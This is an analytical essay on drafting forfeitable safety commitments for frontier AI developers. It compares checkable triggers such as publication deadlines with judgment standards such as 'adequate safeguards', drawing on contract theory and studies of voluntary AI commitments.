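# Verifiable triggers and judgment standards in forfeitable AI safety commitments

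## Forfeitable commitments and the conditions that trigger them

A forfeitable commitment is a promise backed by money or another asset that the promisor loses if a condition written down in advance, called the trigger, is met. In AI safety, the promisor would be a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, and the promise would concern how it tests, guards or releases those models. The trigger may be easy to check, such as a missed publication date, or it may require judgment, such as a failure to keep "adequate safeguards".

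Suppose a developer deposits $100 million with a bank for two years. The contract names a trigger, a recipient (such as a fund for safety research) and an adjudicator (a court, an arbitrator or a technical expert) who decides whether the trigger has occurred. If the adjudicator has not found against the developer after two years, the bank returns the money. If somebody alleges a breach and the adjudicator agrees, the bank pays the money to the recipient, whether or not the breach hurt anyone. Ordinary liability usually requires a claimant to show harm first, which works poorly for risks where the harm might be very large.

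No frontier developer appears to have publicly put up a deposit that it would forfeit for breaking a safety commitment, though a private contract could exist without leaving much trace. Developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer described the promises in these frameworks as if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, sixteen companies had announced that they intended to write something similar, and most of the discussion concerned voluntary promises. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise may damage its reputation, but it doesn't forfeit a deposit.

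The primer also gives the example of a model that can coach a malicious actor through producing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined actor would "reliably fail" to extract that advice, and may store it only where theft by terrorists is "highly unlikely". This wording is sensible for a policy, but if $100 million depended on it, the first dispute would be over what "reliably" means.

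The closest published proposal is for "AI risk bonds", modelled on the catastrophe bonds that insurers use to pass hurricane and earthquake risk to investors. A developer sells the bond to investors, and their principal is held in escrow. If a harmful event occurs that the developer defined before the sale, some or all of the principal is used to compensate the victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back with a return. Independent auditors rate the developer's risk management and the credibility of the trigger. Investors who find the trigger too vague or too narrow ask for a higher yield or refuse to buy.

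The proposal comes with a small economic model in which an investor chooses between a safe asset and a bond that pays nothing if the AI system's impact falls below a threshold. Investors accept a lower return on the bond when they expect the system to have a better impact. They require a higher return when they are more uncertain about that impact, provided they expect it to be above the threshold. In the model, a developer that manages its risks better or discloses more about its system therefore raises money more cheaply.

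Forfeitable commitments and AI risk bonds both lock up money against a written trigger, but the money at stake in a bond belongs to the investors. The developer's incentive comes from the yield it must offer when it sells the bond. After that, the bondholders bear any payout, and the developer is hurt only through damage to its reputation and a higher cost for its next bond. The bond's trigger is a bad outcome from the AI system rather than a broken promise by the company. The proposal leaves each issuer to define that outcome, on the grounds that any fixed list would soon be out of date. Issuers therefore still face the problem of drafting the trigger, and investors have to police their definitions.

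### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study incomplete contracts (contracts that fail to provide the best obligation for every circumstance) call a fact observable if the parties know it and verifiable if they could prove it to a court or another outsider. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, cite 1988 work by Oliver Hart and John Moore for the premise that parties will not make a contract depend on facts they cannot verify. They count Schwartz (1992), in *Relational Contracts in the Courts*, among the many legal scholars who adopted this premise.

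Hart's favourite example was the book in which it appears. Anybody can read the book and judge its quality, but if his royalties had depended on quality, neither he nor Oxford University Press could easily have proved in a dispute whether the book met the agreed standard. So the royalties depend on sales, a provable fact that serves as a proxy for quality.

A safety commitment often starts from a worse position than Hart's, since he and his publisher could both read the book. The developer knows what went into a training run and the other side usually does not, so the fact isn't even observable in the economists' sense. Some remedies in the literature depend on both parties being informed. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design*, describe a contract that sets a price of $100 if demand for a good is low and $200 if it is high. Both parties know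 the level of demand, but the court doesn't. Each party reports it to the court, and if the reports differ, both go to jail for a long time, so each has every reason to tell the truth. As Scott and Triantis point out, no civil court runs on these rules. With only one informed party, there would also be no second report to compare.

In their 2006 article, Scott and Triantis also object to treating verifiability as a yes-or-no property. They define a fact as nonverifiable when the cost of proving it at trial exceeds the incentive benefit of the clause that depends on it. Civil courts choose between the evidence that two self-interested parties bring rather than investigating the facts themselves, and they need only find one account more likely than the other. This standard is much lower than certainty, and many facts that an economist would dismiss as nonverifiable can meet it.

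"Verifiable" will therefore mean provable at a cost worth paying, so the same fact can be verifiable under one contract and nonverifiable under another. If a forensic reconstruction of a training run costs $5 million, nobody would pay that to police a promise about the formatting of a report, but it might be a low price for policing a promise to keep a dangerous model out of circulation.

Dimitri (2018), in *A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts*, uses a looser definition: a contract is verifiable if there could be a court with the skill to judge it correctly, even if the monitoring that the court needed were ruinously expensive. That may be the right notion for a theorem, but someone drafting a trigger needs monitoring that the parties can afford. Dimitri's account does show more clearly than the cost definition that a court must justify its verdict, while the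 parties need not justify what they believe. A developer's engineers may be quite sure that a model's safeguards are poor and still have little evidence to give an adjudicator beyond their own conviction.

In *"Observable" and "verifiable"*, Lind and Nyström (2007) argue that whether a fact can be verified is almost entirely within the parties' control. They take a standard example of a fact that is observable but supposedly unverifiable, the effort of a university teacher. A professor hires two people with matching backgrounds to teach the same course to two groups of students, and concludes that one has worked much harder. That teacher has rewritten the syllabus, updated the handouts and asked colleagues for recent examples, while the other has reused last year's material and copied a multiple-choice exam from another university's website. The students' evaluations differ too. Lind and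 Nyström argue that the professor could show almost all of this evidence to an outsider, and could have filled any gaps by keeping computer logs and recording conversations from the start. If he cannot prove his case afterwards, it is because he decided beforehand that such records were not worth keeping.

The argument is persuasive about the teacher, although it treats recording colleagues around the clock as a minor burden, and few colleagues would agree to it. It also applies to AI developers, with one serious reservation. A developer could back a promise about training data by agreeing to keep complete, tamper-evident logs and let an auditor inspect them, which would make much that is now private provable. But unlike the professor, who was collecting records on somebody else, the developer would be recording itself, and the logs would be evidence only of what it put into them. To show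 that a kind of data was never used, an auditor would need some assurance that no training took place outside the logs.

### Rules and standards

The second distinction, between rules and standards, concerns when a term gets its content. A rule, also called a bright line, has its content before the conduct takes place, while a standard, such as "adequate" or "reasonable", gets its content afterwards, when someone judges the conduct. Scott and Triantis take this distinction from Louis Kaplow and others, who had applied it to legislation, and use it in a theory of when contracting parties should spend on drafting and when on litigation.

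Their example is a contract for a widget. If the contract requires the widget to weigh ten pounds, the parties have already settled which fact counts. The court only has to decide whether to believe, say, the seller's agent, who weighed the widget just before delivery, or the buyer's agent, who weighed it the day after. If the contract instead requires "merchantable quality", the court must decide which facts bear on merchantability, and how much each should count, before it turns to the evidence. Weight may be one of several such facts.

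An adjudicator asked to decide whether a developer had "adequate safeguards" would face the same two tasks. The first would be to decide what adequacy depends on, which could be how often outside testers got forbidden answers from the model, how the developer stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or what rival companies were doing at the time. The second would be to find out what the developer did.

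The distinction between rules and standards is different from the distinction between provable and unprovable terms, because a precise rule can depend on conduct that outsiders cannot observe. One of Hart's examples is a contract to pay £1 million if the other party makes a particular investment. The clause is exact, but Hart says it is unenforceable because no outsider knows whether the investment took place. Scott and Triantis observe that he classes both this clause and the quality of his book as nonverifiable, although they differ greatly in precision.

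Four possible triggers for the $100 million deposit separate the two questions.

| | Cheap to prove | Hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise (rule)** | Publish a risk report by 30 June | Never train on a named kind of data |
| **Vague (standard)** | Publish a "readable" summary of the report | Keep "adequate safeguards" |

Anyone can check on 1 July whether the developer has published the report on its website. A promise to exclude certain training data can be equally precise, yet a developer could clearly breach it for years without anyone outside knowing. If the contract forbids training on detailed laboratory protocols for growing dangerous pathogens, such a protocol is easy to recognize, but it is hard to find out whether one was among the many documents used in training.

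The "readable" summary is the least obvious fit among the conditions that are easy to verify, but it belongs there because all the evidence is in one short document. The adjudicator can read it in an afternoon, or give it to a dozen laypeople with a few questions about what it says, and nobody has to search the developer's servers. Readability does partly resemble the quality of Hart's book, which he treated as unverifiable. Verdicts on borderline summaries will be hard to predict, but most summaries are clearly readable or clearly not. As Lind and Nyström point out, we don't call the length of a stick unverifiable just because two sticks are sometimes too close to tell apart.

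"Adequate safeguards" presents both difficulties because the adjudicator must decide what "adequate" requires and find out what happened inside the company. It is also the only one of the four triggers that refers directly to whether the model is protected.

### How much a trigger deters

A simple formula puts these differences on a common scale. Let the developer's saving from breaking its promise be some amount of money: the salaries it doesn't pay, the revenue it earns by releasing a model sooner. If it breaks the promise it runs a certain chance of losing the bond, which here just means the deposit. If it keeps the promise it may lose the bond anyway, because adjudicators make mistakes. What discourages a breach is the difference that the breach makes:

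*deterrent = bond × (chance of forfeiture if the promise is broken − chance of forfeiture if it is kept)*

A developer that cares only about expected money keeps its promise when the saving from breaking it is smaller than this figure.

In an invented example, a developer that misses a 30 June publication deadline loses its $100 million bond with a probability of 0.98. If it publishes on time, it still has a 0.01 probability of losing the bond, perhaps because of a dispute over whether the page was accessible that evening. The deterrent is $100 million × (0.98 − 0.01), or $97 million. Suppose a second commitment, also backed by a $100 million bond, requires "adequate safeguards", and the probability of losing the bond is 0.6 with poor safeguards and 0.3 with good ones. The deterrent is then $100 million × (0.6 − 0.3), or $30 million. A company that could save $50 million by breaching either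 commitment would meet the deadline but breach the safeguards commitment.

These numbers reflect two kinds of error. A false forfeiture occurs when the developer loses the money despite keeping its promise in substance, and a missed breach occurs when it keeps the money despite breaking its promise in substance. The standard in the example produces both. False forfeitures weaken deterrence, and they also impose an expected loss on well-behaved developers that the deterrent figure doesn't show. A developer that fully intends to behave well expects to lose $1 million under the deadline clause and $30 million under the safeguards clause. A larger bond would increase that loss. To get $97 million of deterrence out of the safeguards clause, the bond would have to be about $323 million. The well-behaved developer would then expect to lose $97 million of it and might reasonably decline to sign.

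The other two cells show that a vague term can deter better than a precise one if the evidence is in plain view. The promise about training data is as exact as the deadline, but suppose the probability that a breach comes to light and leads to forfeiture is only 0.1, against 0.01 for a developer that kept its word. The deterrent is then $9 million, the weakest of the four. The promise of a readable summary is openly vague, but 0.9 and 0.1 might be fair, which gives $80 million. All of these numbers are made up, and someone who thinks leaks from AI companies are common would use a higher probability of forfeiture for a breach of the training data promise. The ordering of the cells depends on such guesses, but the possibility that a vague term deters better than a precise one does not.

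The reasoning behind the formula is standard in the economics of law. In Scott and Triantis's version, an agent has promised to invest $60 in a venture, would prefer to invest $30, and owes a fixed sum if it falls short. The court sees only a noisy signal of what the agent did, so it will sometimes penalize an agent that invested $60 and sometimes excuse one that invested $30. They conclude that the clause still improves the agent's incentive somewhat, as long as liability is more likely at $30 than at $60. The improvement may still not be worth the cost of enforcement. When the agent can choose any amount and owes more the further it falls short, they find the direction of the effect harder to determine, because court errors can lead the agent to invest too little or too much.

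Each probability in the formula combines several events, because someone must suspect a breach and bring a claim before an adjudicator can rule on it. Adjudication errors therefore affect both the verdict and whether anyone brings a claim. Scott and Triantis report from work by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that the prospect of guilty defendants escaping discourages claimants, while the prospect of innocent ones losing encourages them. The probabilities that matter are the developer's own estimates when it decides what to do. If its managers believe the verdict would be the same whatever they did, the two probabilities are equal and a bond of any size has no deterrent effect.

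The formula does not account for how much the promised conduct matters, whatever probabilities are used. In the example, the deterrent against failing to publish a document by a set date is $97 million, while the deterrent against weak safeguards is $30 million. On 29 June, a developer could publish a truthful report that its newest model has weak safeguards, then release the model on 1 July and collect its deposit at the end of the term.

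## The case for triggers that anyone can check

A defender of checkable triggers can accept that a developer that admits to weak safeguards still gets its deposit back, because the public at least knows that the safeguards are weak. Under the "adequate safeguards" clause, the public might have only an allegation, a denial and a long argument between expert witnesses.

The first reason to make forfeiture depend only on checkable facts is that outsiders can notice a breach. Any journalist, competitor or student can see that a company has missed a publication date, but a breach of the safeguards clause may come to light only if an employee reports it, and that employee may hold shares in the company and so have a financial reason to stay quiet.

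A claim is also cheap to prove when anyone can check the trigger. The claimant needs a few dated copies of a web page, not access to the developer's servers or experts to interpret what is on them. If the money would go to a small research charity, that low cost could decide whether anyone brings a claim. A developer could sensibly spend $20 million on lawyers to save a $100 million deposit, and few charities could match that.

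The developer benefits too, because it knows in advance what to do. It can assign the report to a named manager, set an internal deadline two weeks early and be almost certain of recovering its deposit. Under the safeguards clause, it could spend heavily on security and still lose the deposit because the adjudicator had a different idea of what was adequate. A company confident of getting its deposit back has less reason to haggle over the amount.

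A trigger that anyone can check also leaves less room for an adjudicator's bias. Few people can assess the safeguards of a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or might like to. An expert who leans towards the company can call its safeguards "adequate" at little risk, since the opposite view would be just as hard to prove, but would look ridiculous ruling that a missing report had been published. A checkable trigger also protects the developer from an adjudicator who dislikes AI companies or would like the charity to have the money.

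"Best efforts" clauses, which are common in commercial contracts, offer sceptics about standards another argument. If Schwartz and others are right that contracts cannot usefully depend on facts that courts cannot verify, a court can enforce such a clause only up to a minimum. It can tell that a distributor who promised best efforts never hired a salesperson, but not whether a distributor with ten salespeople should have hired twelve, or how hard the ten tried. Likewise, a court could rule against a developer that had no safeguards, but it would struggle with one that tested a model for three weeks when six would have been wiser. On this view, the parties lose little by writing the minimum into the contract, and they gain by knowing where it lies. The argument depends on its premise about courts, and Scott and Triantis's point that verifiability depends on cost gives some reason to doubt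 that premise.

### The missed-deadline clause in full

"Publish a risk report by 30 June" is not yet a clause on which anyone should stake $100 million. It doesn't settle what counts as a risk report, where the report must appear or whose 30 June is meant. A fuller version might read:

> By 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2027, the Developer shall publish a report titled "Frontier Risk Report" on its main website, on a page that anyone can open without an account or payment. The report shall name every model that the Developer offered to paying customers between 1 January and 31 May 2027. For each model, it shall give the date and result of every test listed in Schedule A, or state that the Developer did not run that test. A document marked as a draft does not count. The Developer shall send an identical copy to the Adjudicator by the same time, and shall keep the page online for twelve months.

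The time zone matters because when a company in San Francisco posts its report at 8 p.m. on 30 June, it is already 3 a.m. on 1 July in UTC. The gap between 31 May and 30 June gives the developer a month to write up its last model. Without that gap, a developer that launched a model on 29 June couldn't report on it in time.

The minimum contents are harder to draft. The clause lets the developer state that it did not run a test, which keeps the adjudicator's task mechanical. For each model and test, the adjudicator looks for a date and a result, or an admission that the test was not run, and does not assess the test's quality. A drafter could ask for more by requiring a "thorough" account of each test, but the trigger would then need judgment. A minimum length wouldn't help, since a long report can contain as little information as a short one.

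The copy sent to the adjudicator settles most questions of fact, because it shows what the document contained and its time of arrival shows that the document existed before the deadline. The adjudicator can check the public page by trying to open it at the deadline and consulting independent web archives. The clause could also provide that a copy received on time is enough if the website fails for less than a day, which would resolve the dispute over whether the page was accessible that evening.

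Some disputes would remain. It may be unclear whether a free preview counts as offering a model to paying customers, or whether an update released under an old name is a new model. The developer might redact a result that would help attackers, so the clause should say whether a redacted result counts, perhaps only if the adjudicator receives the full version. A government might forbid publication. The developer could also invent its results and still satisfy the clause as written. A second trigger for knowingly false results would be sensible, but the evidence for it would again be inside the company.

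These gaps are real, but a careful drafter can foresee most of them and close them with another sentence. One has already come up in practice. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI posted a draft that month and said it would publish a revised version within three months. The finished framework is dated August 2025.

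If xAI had backed its first promise with a deposit, people could have disputed whether the deposit was forfeited, because the Seoul text left unclear whether a draft was enough. The second promise leaves much less room for dispute. Lawyers might have disagreed over which day in February the three months began, but by August the deadline had passed on any count. Outsiders needed only a calendar and the company's website to check. The delay doesn't show how careful xAI was with its models during those months.

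### Eight commitments as thirty questions

xAI had at least named a period. Most of what AI companies have promised is looser, and anyone who wants checkable triggers has to ask whether such promises can be turned into yes-or-no questions without losing most of their content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, attempted this with eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

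The researchers found that the commitments did not give criteria clear enough to decide whether a company had kept them. They therefore turned phrases from the text into yes-or-no indicators. The promise to empower "trust and safety teams", for example, became a test of whether the company identifies such a team and whether its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. With 30 indicators and 16 companies, there were 480 pairs to score. Two of the researchers scored each pair separately, giving a source and a quotation each time, and the whole group settled disagreements. They counted only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024.

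On average, companies satisfied 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, had the six highest scores. The averages for the eight commitments varied about as widely.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 4 | 92% |
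| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

A zero in the table means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Except for the one on public reporting, the commitments did not require companies to publish anything about how they kept them. A company might guard its weights very well and say nothing about it because a description would help thieves. The drafters of a forfeitable commitment can make silence a breach by requiring the company to publish the evidence, but the clause then covers publication rather than security.

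The top score in the table is also misleading. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but eight of those fourteen passed because they don't develop models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that do develop such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Some indicators stayed vague after the conversion. "Protect children" could refer to what a model generates or to how young its users are, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum. Meta got the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers came to doubt whether commitments this general mean much. A yes-or-no score also could not show how much a company had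 done, such as how many weeks it had spent red-teaming.

The agreement rate between the two scorers is probably the study's most useful number for anyone drafting a trigger. They gave the same score in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, and it may be for a research project, but roughly half of all the scores were positive, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. If a deposit had depended on each answer, the scorers would initially have disagreed about 117 deposits.

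Even the final scores are inconsistent. The abstract gives the average score for model weight security as 17%, but the body of the paper gives 22.9%. The paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while its chart gives Palantir full marks, and that difference would produce exactly this gap. This is a small error in an academic paper, but in a contract it could lead to a lawsuit.

This counts less against checkable triggers than it might seem to. The researchers refined their criteria during scoring, after the companies had acted, like an adjudicator who has to decide what a standard means. Companies that signed in July 2023 could not have read the 30 indicators first. If the criteria had been in the original text, the companies could have objected to the unclear ones and planned around the rest. Wang and colleagues recommend much the same for future commitments, namely that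 they state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did about each part. With a fixed date and a list of required contents, that reporting requirement would be a missed-deadline trigger.

### "Believe" and "should"

The 2026 White House agreement on frontier models took the opposite approach. On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". It closely echoed the 2023 commitments, as Sanger (2026) observed in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, but was less detailed.

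Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces much of the text. The companies "believe" that each "should" have four layers of controls and audits. These are internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

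In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin objects to the accord's use of "believe" and "should". He is a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on foreign investments that raise national security risks. He explains that the law requires the committee's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A government lawyer would replace "believe" and "should" in such an agreement with "will" or "shall", because nobody could ever show statements using the original verbs to be false. Martin finds "will" only near the end of the accord, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

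He is right about the verbs, although the accord also contains a firmer sentence, in which the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A deposit could depend on that sentence. But better verbs would help a drafter only a little. "Each company shall implement robust internal controls" is a proper obligation, and the adjudicator would still have to decide what "robust" means. The Cato Institute, which is much friendlier to the accord, calls the companies' responsibilities "explicit and clear" and then asks which agency or document would determine whether the controls are robust. If nobody knows the answer, the responsibilities aren't very clear. Cato also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public commitments, but the commission would also have to decide what "robust" means.

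Some of the four layers could become checkable triggers much more easily than others. The board committee is the easiest, because a clause can set a date by which the company must name the members and list the ties to the company that disqualify someone. The external auditor comes next. As a National Law Review commentary points out, the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how the auditor should test or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. A contract could settle at least the formal parts by requiring the company to name an auditor that has earned no more than 5% of its income from the company in the past three years, and to publish the auditor's full conclusions by 31 March.

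The internal controls are hard to turn into triggers that anyone can check. A clause can require that they exist and are documented, but the accord leaves the auditor to decide whether they work. The internal team's work is hardly easier to check, since its job is to make sure that the controls operate as intended and that the company deals with any problems. A checkable version of the accord would therefore guarantee that there are people to check the controls and that their findings are published, but would leave those people to judge the controls themselves.

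Martin's comparison also complicates the case for checkable triggers. The first legal requirement on his list is that an agreement be effective, which is itself a judgment standard. The foreign-investment rules require that somebody can verify and monitor compliance, but they don't treat that as a substitute for reducing the risk.

### Harmless slips and trivial compliance

A bright-line trigger imposes the full penalty even for a minor breach. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations a few days after the deadline in its own safety framework, and it judged that the delay had created very little risk. If the company had staked $100 million on meeting that deadline, it would have lost the full amount.

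The usual reply is that a developer with that much at stake would have finished early. This is convincing for a publication date but less convincing for evaluations, which the developer might speed up by doing them badly. A better answer is to make the loss grow with the delay. If each late day costs $2 million, a three-day delay costs $6 million and a fifty-day delay costs the full $100 million. A delay like Anthropic's would then be expensive and embarrassing, while a delay like xAI's would cost the whole deposit. Anyone could still check the trigger, because calculating the loss takes only multiplication. Letting the adjudicator excuse "harmless" delays would also spare the developer, but the adjudicator would then have to judge which delays were harmless.

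Anthropic's case raises another problem, which a sliding scale doesn't solve. The public learned of the delay because Anthropic disclosed it. The date a company completes an internal evaluation is precise but almost invisible from outside, so, like the training-data promise, it is hard to prove. A deposit that depended on that date would have penalized Anthropic for its honesty and taught other companies to keep quiet. If money is to depend on the timing of evaluations, the contract should use a date outsiders can see, such as when the developer publishes the results or an external tester confirms receiving them.

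The other common objection is that checkable triggers reward trivial compliance, and the scores from the 2023 commitments lend it some support. All sixteen companies satisfied the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. All sixteen also satisfied the one for joining a forum where companies share information, because all of them belonged to the same government-run consortium. Only seven, however, got the point for a forum that shares information about risks. A developer that helped draft its own triggers would naturally prefer the first kind. (Whether it would also divert effort from unmeasured work, or aim to land just on the right side of a threshold, is a separate worry.)

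But not every checkable minimum is trivial. One of the plainest of the 30 indicators was whether a company reported its safety evaluations, and only five of the sixteen companies satisfied it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the other eleven mainly build on other companies' models and perhaps had less to report. Still, a deposit tied to this requirement would have given several large companies a reason to change what they did. We can't tell from these scores how many would have changed, since no money was at stake.

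A minimum of this kind also gives other people information they can use. Once a developer has published its test results, outside researchers can try to reproduce them, customers can ask why a test is missing and employees can compare the report with what they saw. A report full of admissions that the developer "did not run this test" satisfies the clause, but it is awkward to show to a regulator or a large customer. The deposit gives the developer a reason to make these admissions, but any further consequences depend on whether someone acts on them.

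## The case for standards judged after the fact

A clause that requires "adequate safeguards" ties the deposit to how well the model is protected, which a reporting deadline cannot do. Companies seem to use such vague terms often in commercial contracts, even though in theory they should avoid terms whose breach is expensive to prove. Scott and Triantis found "best efforts" terms in about 17% of the 24,965 contracts in a University of Missouri library, and "reasonable" terms in 53%.

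Triantis (2002) took up this puzzle in *The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms*, replying to Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, who had argued that American sales law was full of vague terms because academics drafted it and vague wording was easier to get adopted. Triantis pointed out that companies choose similar terms for themselves, even though they have their own money at stake and usually want to stay out of court. Scott later joined him in looking for an explanation.

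Haste and self-interest may explain some of the vagueness. The managers who negotiate a contract may have changed jobs before anyone sues, and investment bankers often earn their fee only if the parties sign. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, doubt that this explains the vagueness in the largest deals. When Pfizer agreed to buy Wyeth, another drug company, for about $68 billion in January 2009, the contract set a fee of $4.5 billion that Pfizer might owe for walking away. It also barred Wyeth from buying any business for more than $50 million. Yet Pfizer could leave without paying if Wyeth suffered a "material adverse effect", which the contract did not define with a figure. Since the lawyers set exact figures for other terms, they probably had a reason for not setting one there.

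### Who chooses the measure, and when

Scott and Triantis's explanation begins with costs. Parties pay for a precise term when they draft it, but most of the cost of a vague term comes later, and only if a dispute reaches a hearing. Suppose engineers and lawyers would charge $3 million to specify adequate safeguards in full, and a trial over the undefined phrase "adequate safeguards" would cost the two sides $20 million. If the chance of a trial is 10%, the phrase costs $2 million on average and is cheaper. The specification would also have to cover many situations that never arise, whereas a court has to consider only the one that did.

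Whether a term is precise or vague also determines who picks the proxies. The parties pick them at signing if the term is precise; otherwise the court picks them at trial from those the two sides propose.

Scott and Triantis illustrate this with the 1978 case *Bloor v. Falstaff*. Falstaff had bought most of the brewer Ballantine's distribution network and owed the seller 50 cents for every barrel sold over six years. Because this royalty made each extra barrel less profitable, the contract also required Falstaff to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's performance with the sales of Rheingold and Schaefer, two brewers of roughly similar size in the same area that distributed their own beer. That test is more demanding than checking whether Falstaff made any effort at all, which is the most that sceptics of "best efforts" clauses expect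 of a court.

The parties could have written that comparison into the contract, as some franchise agreements do. Whether they should have depends on who would know more when choosing, the parties at signing or a judge later. The parties know their business better than any judge will, but at signing they don't know what will happen. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975), the parties had tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for one type of crude oil. After the government began to regulate oil prices, the published price stopped following the market, and the court refused to choose a replacement. If the contract had added "or any other appropriate index", the court would have had permission to choose one.

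However, Scott and Triantis argue that a court's later knowledge improves incentives only if the promisor also had that knowledge when it had to act. An AI developer might release a model in January with filters that stop every known attack, and someone might publish a new attack in March. A tribunal that condemned the release because of the new attack would be punishing the developer for failing to predict it. Developers could respond to that threat only by guessing at future attacks.

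But a promise to keep adequate safeguards for two years also covers April. By then the developer knows about the attack, so a tribunal can fairly ask how quickly the developer responded. Nobody drafting the contract a year earlier could have named this attack or set a sensible deadline for fixing it. The case for a standard is therefore stronger for maintaining safeguards than for the original decision to release.

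### What each side would bring to a hearing

The likely proxies for "adequate" are not hard to list.

| Evidence | The claimant would stress | The developer would stress |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team results | How quickly testers obtained forbidden answers | How many attempts failed, and how much skill the others took |
| Rivals' practice | A protection that a competitor uses and the developer left out | The many competitors that do no more |
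| Incident history | Known misuse, leaks and slow repairs | Long periods without known harm |
| Expert testimony | What a careful company could have done | How little the extra work would have achieved |
| The developer's own records | Staff warnings and departures from its safety framework | Risk assessments and the reasons for each decision |

Red-team results would probably be the strongest evidence, provided that independent testers had attacked the version that customers used. Even so, the adjudicator would have to interpret the success rate. If testers obtain complete instructions for a weapon in three attempts out of a thousand, the developer will point out that its safeguards held 99.7% of the time. The claimant will reply that an attacker can make a thousand attempts in an afternoon. The adjudicator would have to ask what resources an attack takes and what the attacker gains from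 one success.

Rivals' practice is easier to establish, but it is a worse guide here than it was in *Bloor*. Rheingold and Schaefer were a good comparison for Falstaff because they owed no royalty that would weaken their incentive to sell beer. Falstaff did owe one, and the "best efforts" clause existed to counter its effect. A safety commitment exists partly to counter the pressure to release models before competitors do, but those competitors are under the same pressure. If they all skip the same precaution, the comparison will make skipping it look normal. The comparison is more useful against a developer that lags behind its rivals, because a protection already in use at another company is evidently feasible.

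Incident history is weak evidence of how good a model's safeguards are. A model with poor safeguards may have a clean record through luck or because nobody noticed the misuse, and a determined attacker can sometimes defeat good safeguards. Repeated incidents of the same kind would be stronger evidence of poor safeguards, especially if the developer knew about the weakness and did not fix it.

Experts would explain this to the adjudicator, and each side would choose experts who support its position. In a 2008 merger dispute, a Delaware judge reprimanded a buyer, Hexion, for selecting and influencing its experts to get an opinion that would let it out of the deal. The adjudicator could appoint a neutral expert, if one can be found.

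Adjudicators can partly offset the developer's control over the evidence. Scott and Triantis point out that civil courts often draw inferences against a party that fails to produce evidence that might clear it. Courts also apply presumptions against the party better placed to know the facts. If goods leave the sender in good condition and a second carrier delivers them damaged, the law presumes that the second carrier damaged them unless it can show otherwise. An adjudicator could similarly ask a developer to explain why its test logs stop three weeks before release. The claimant would still need enough evidence to start a case.

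A developer could neglect its safeguards and later propose whichever proxy makes it look best. But the claimant can propose other proxies, and Scott and Triantis see no general reason why the promisor should win that argument more often. They add that a court's uncertain choice between two good proxies can give better incentives than a bad proxy that is certain to apply.

Triantis saw an advantage in uncertainty about what evidence an adjudicator will use. A party that expects a dispute can invest in evidence instead of performance, for example by creating helpful records, sponsoring research for a future expert to cite or destroying damaging documents. Under a precise term, it knows which evidence will count. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million improving its model's result on one named test without making the model safer. If the whole $100 million deposit depends on that test, the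 money is well spent. If there is only a one-in-twenty chance that an adjudicator will rely on the test, the same work protects an expected $5 million at most. Real safeguards, which should improve the results on every plausible test, then become relatively more attractive.

This works only if the plausible tests all relate to safety. A developer could also respond to the uncertainty by paying lawyers to predict how the adjudicator will rule, or by doing too much or too little about safety.

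### Legal costs as a filter

Triantis suggested in 2002 that the cost of a trial, usually seen as a drawback of vague terms, could also be useful because it can separate honest claims from dishonest ones even when the court can't. In his example, a seller has promised to deliver a widget for $10. Making it turns out to cost either $12 or $14, and the contract excuses the seller if the cost is $14. Persuading a court that the cost is $14 takes $3 of evidence, whether or not the claim is true. A seller whose cost is $14 would lose $4 by delivering, so it pays the $3 instead. A seller whose cost is $12 would lose only $2 by delivering, so it delivers rather than make a false claim.

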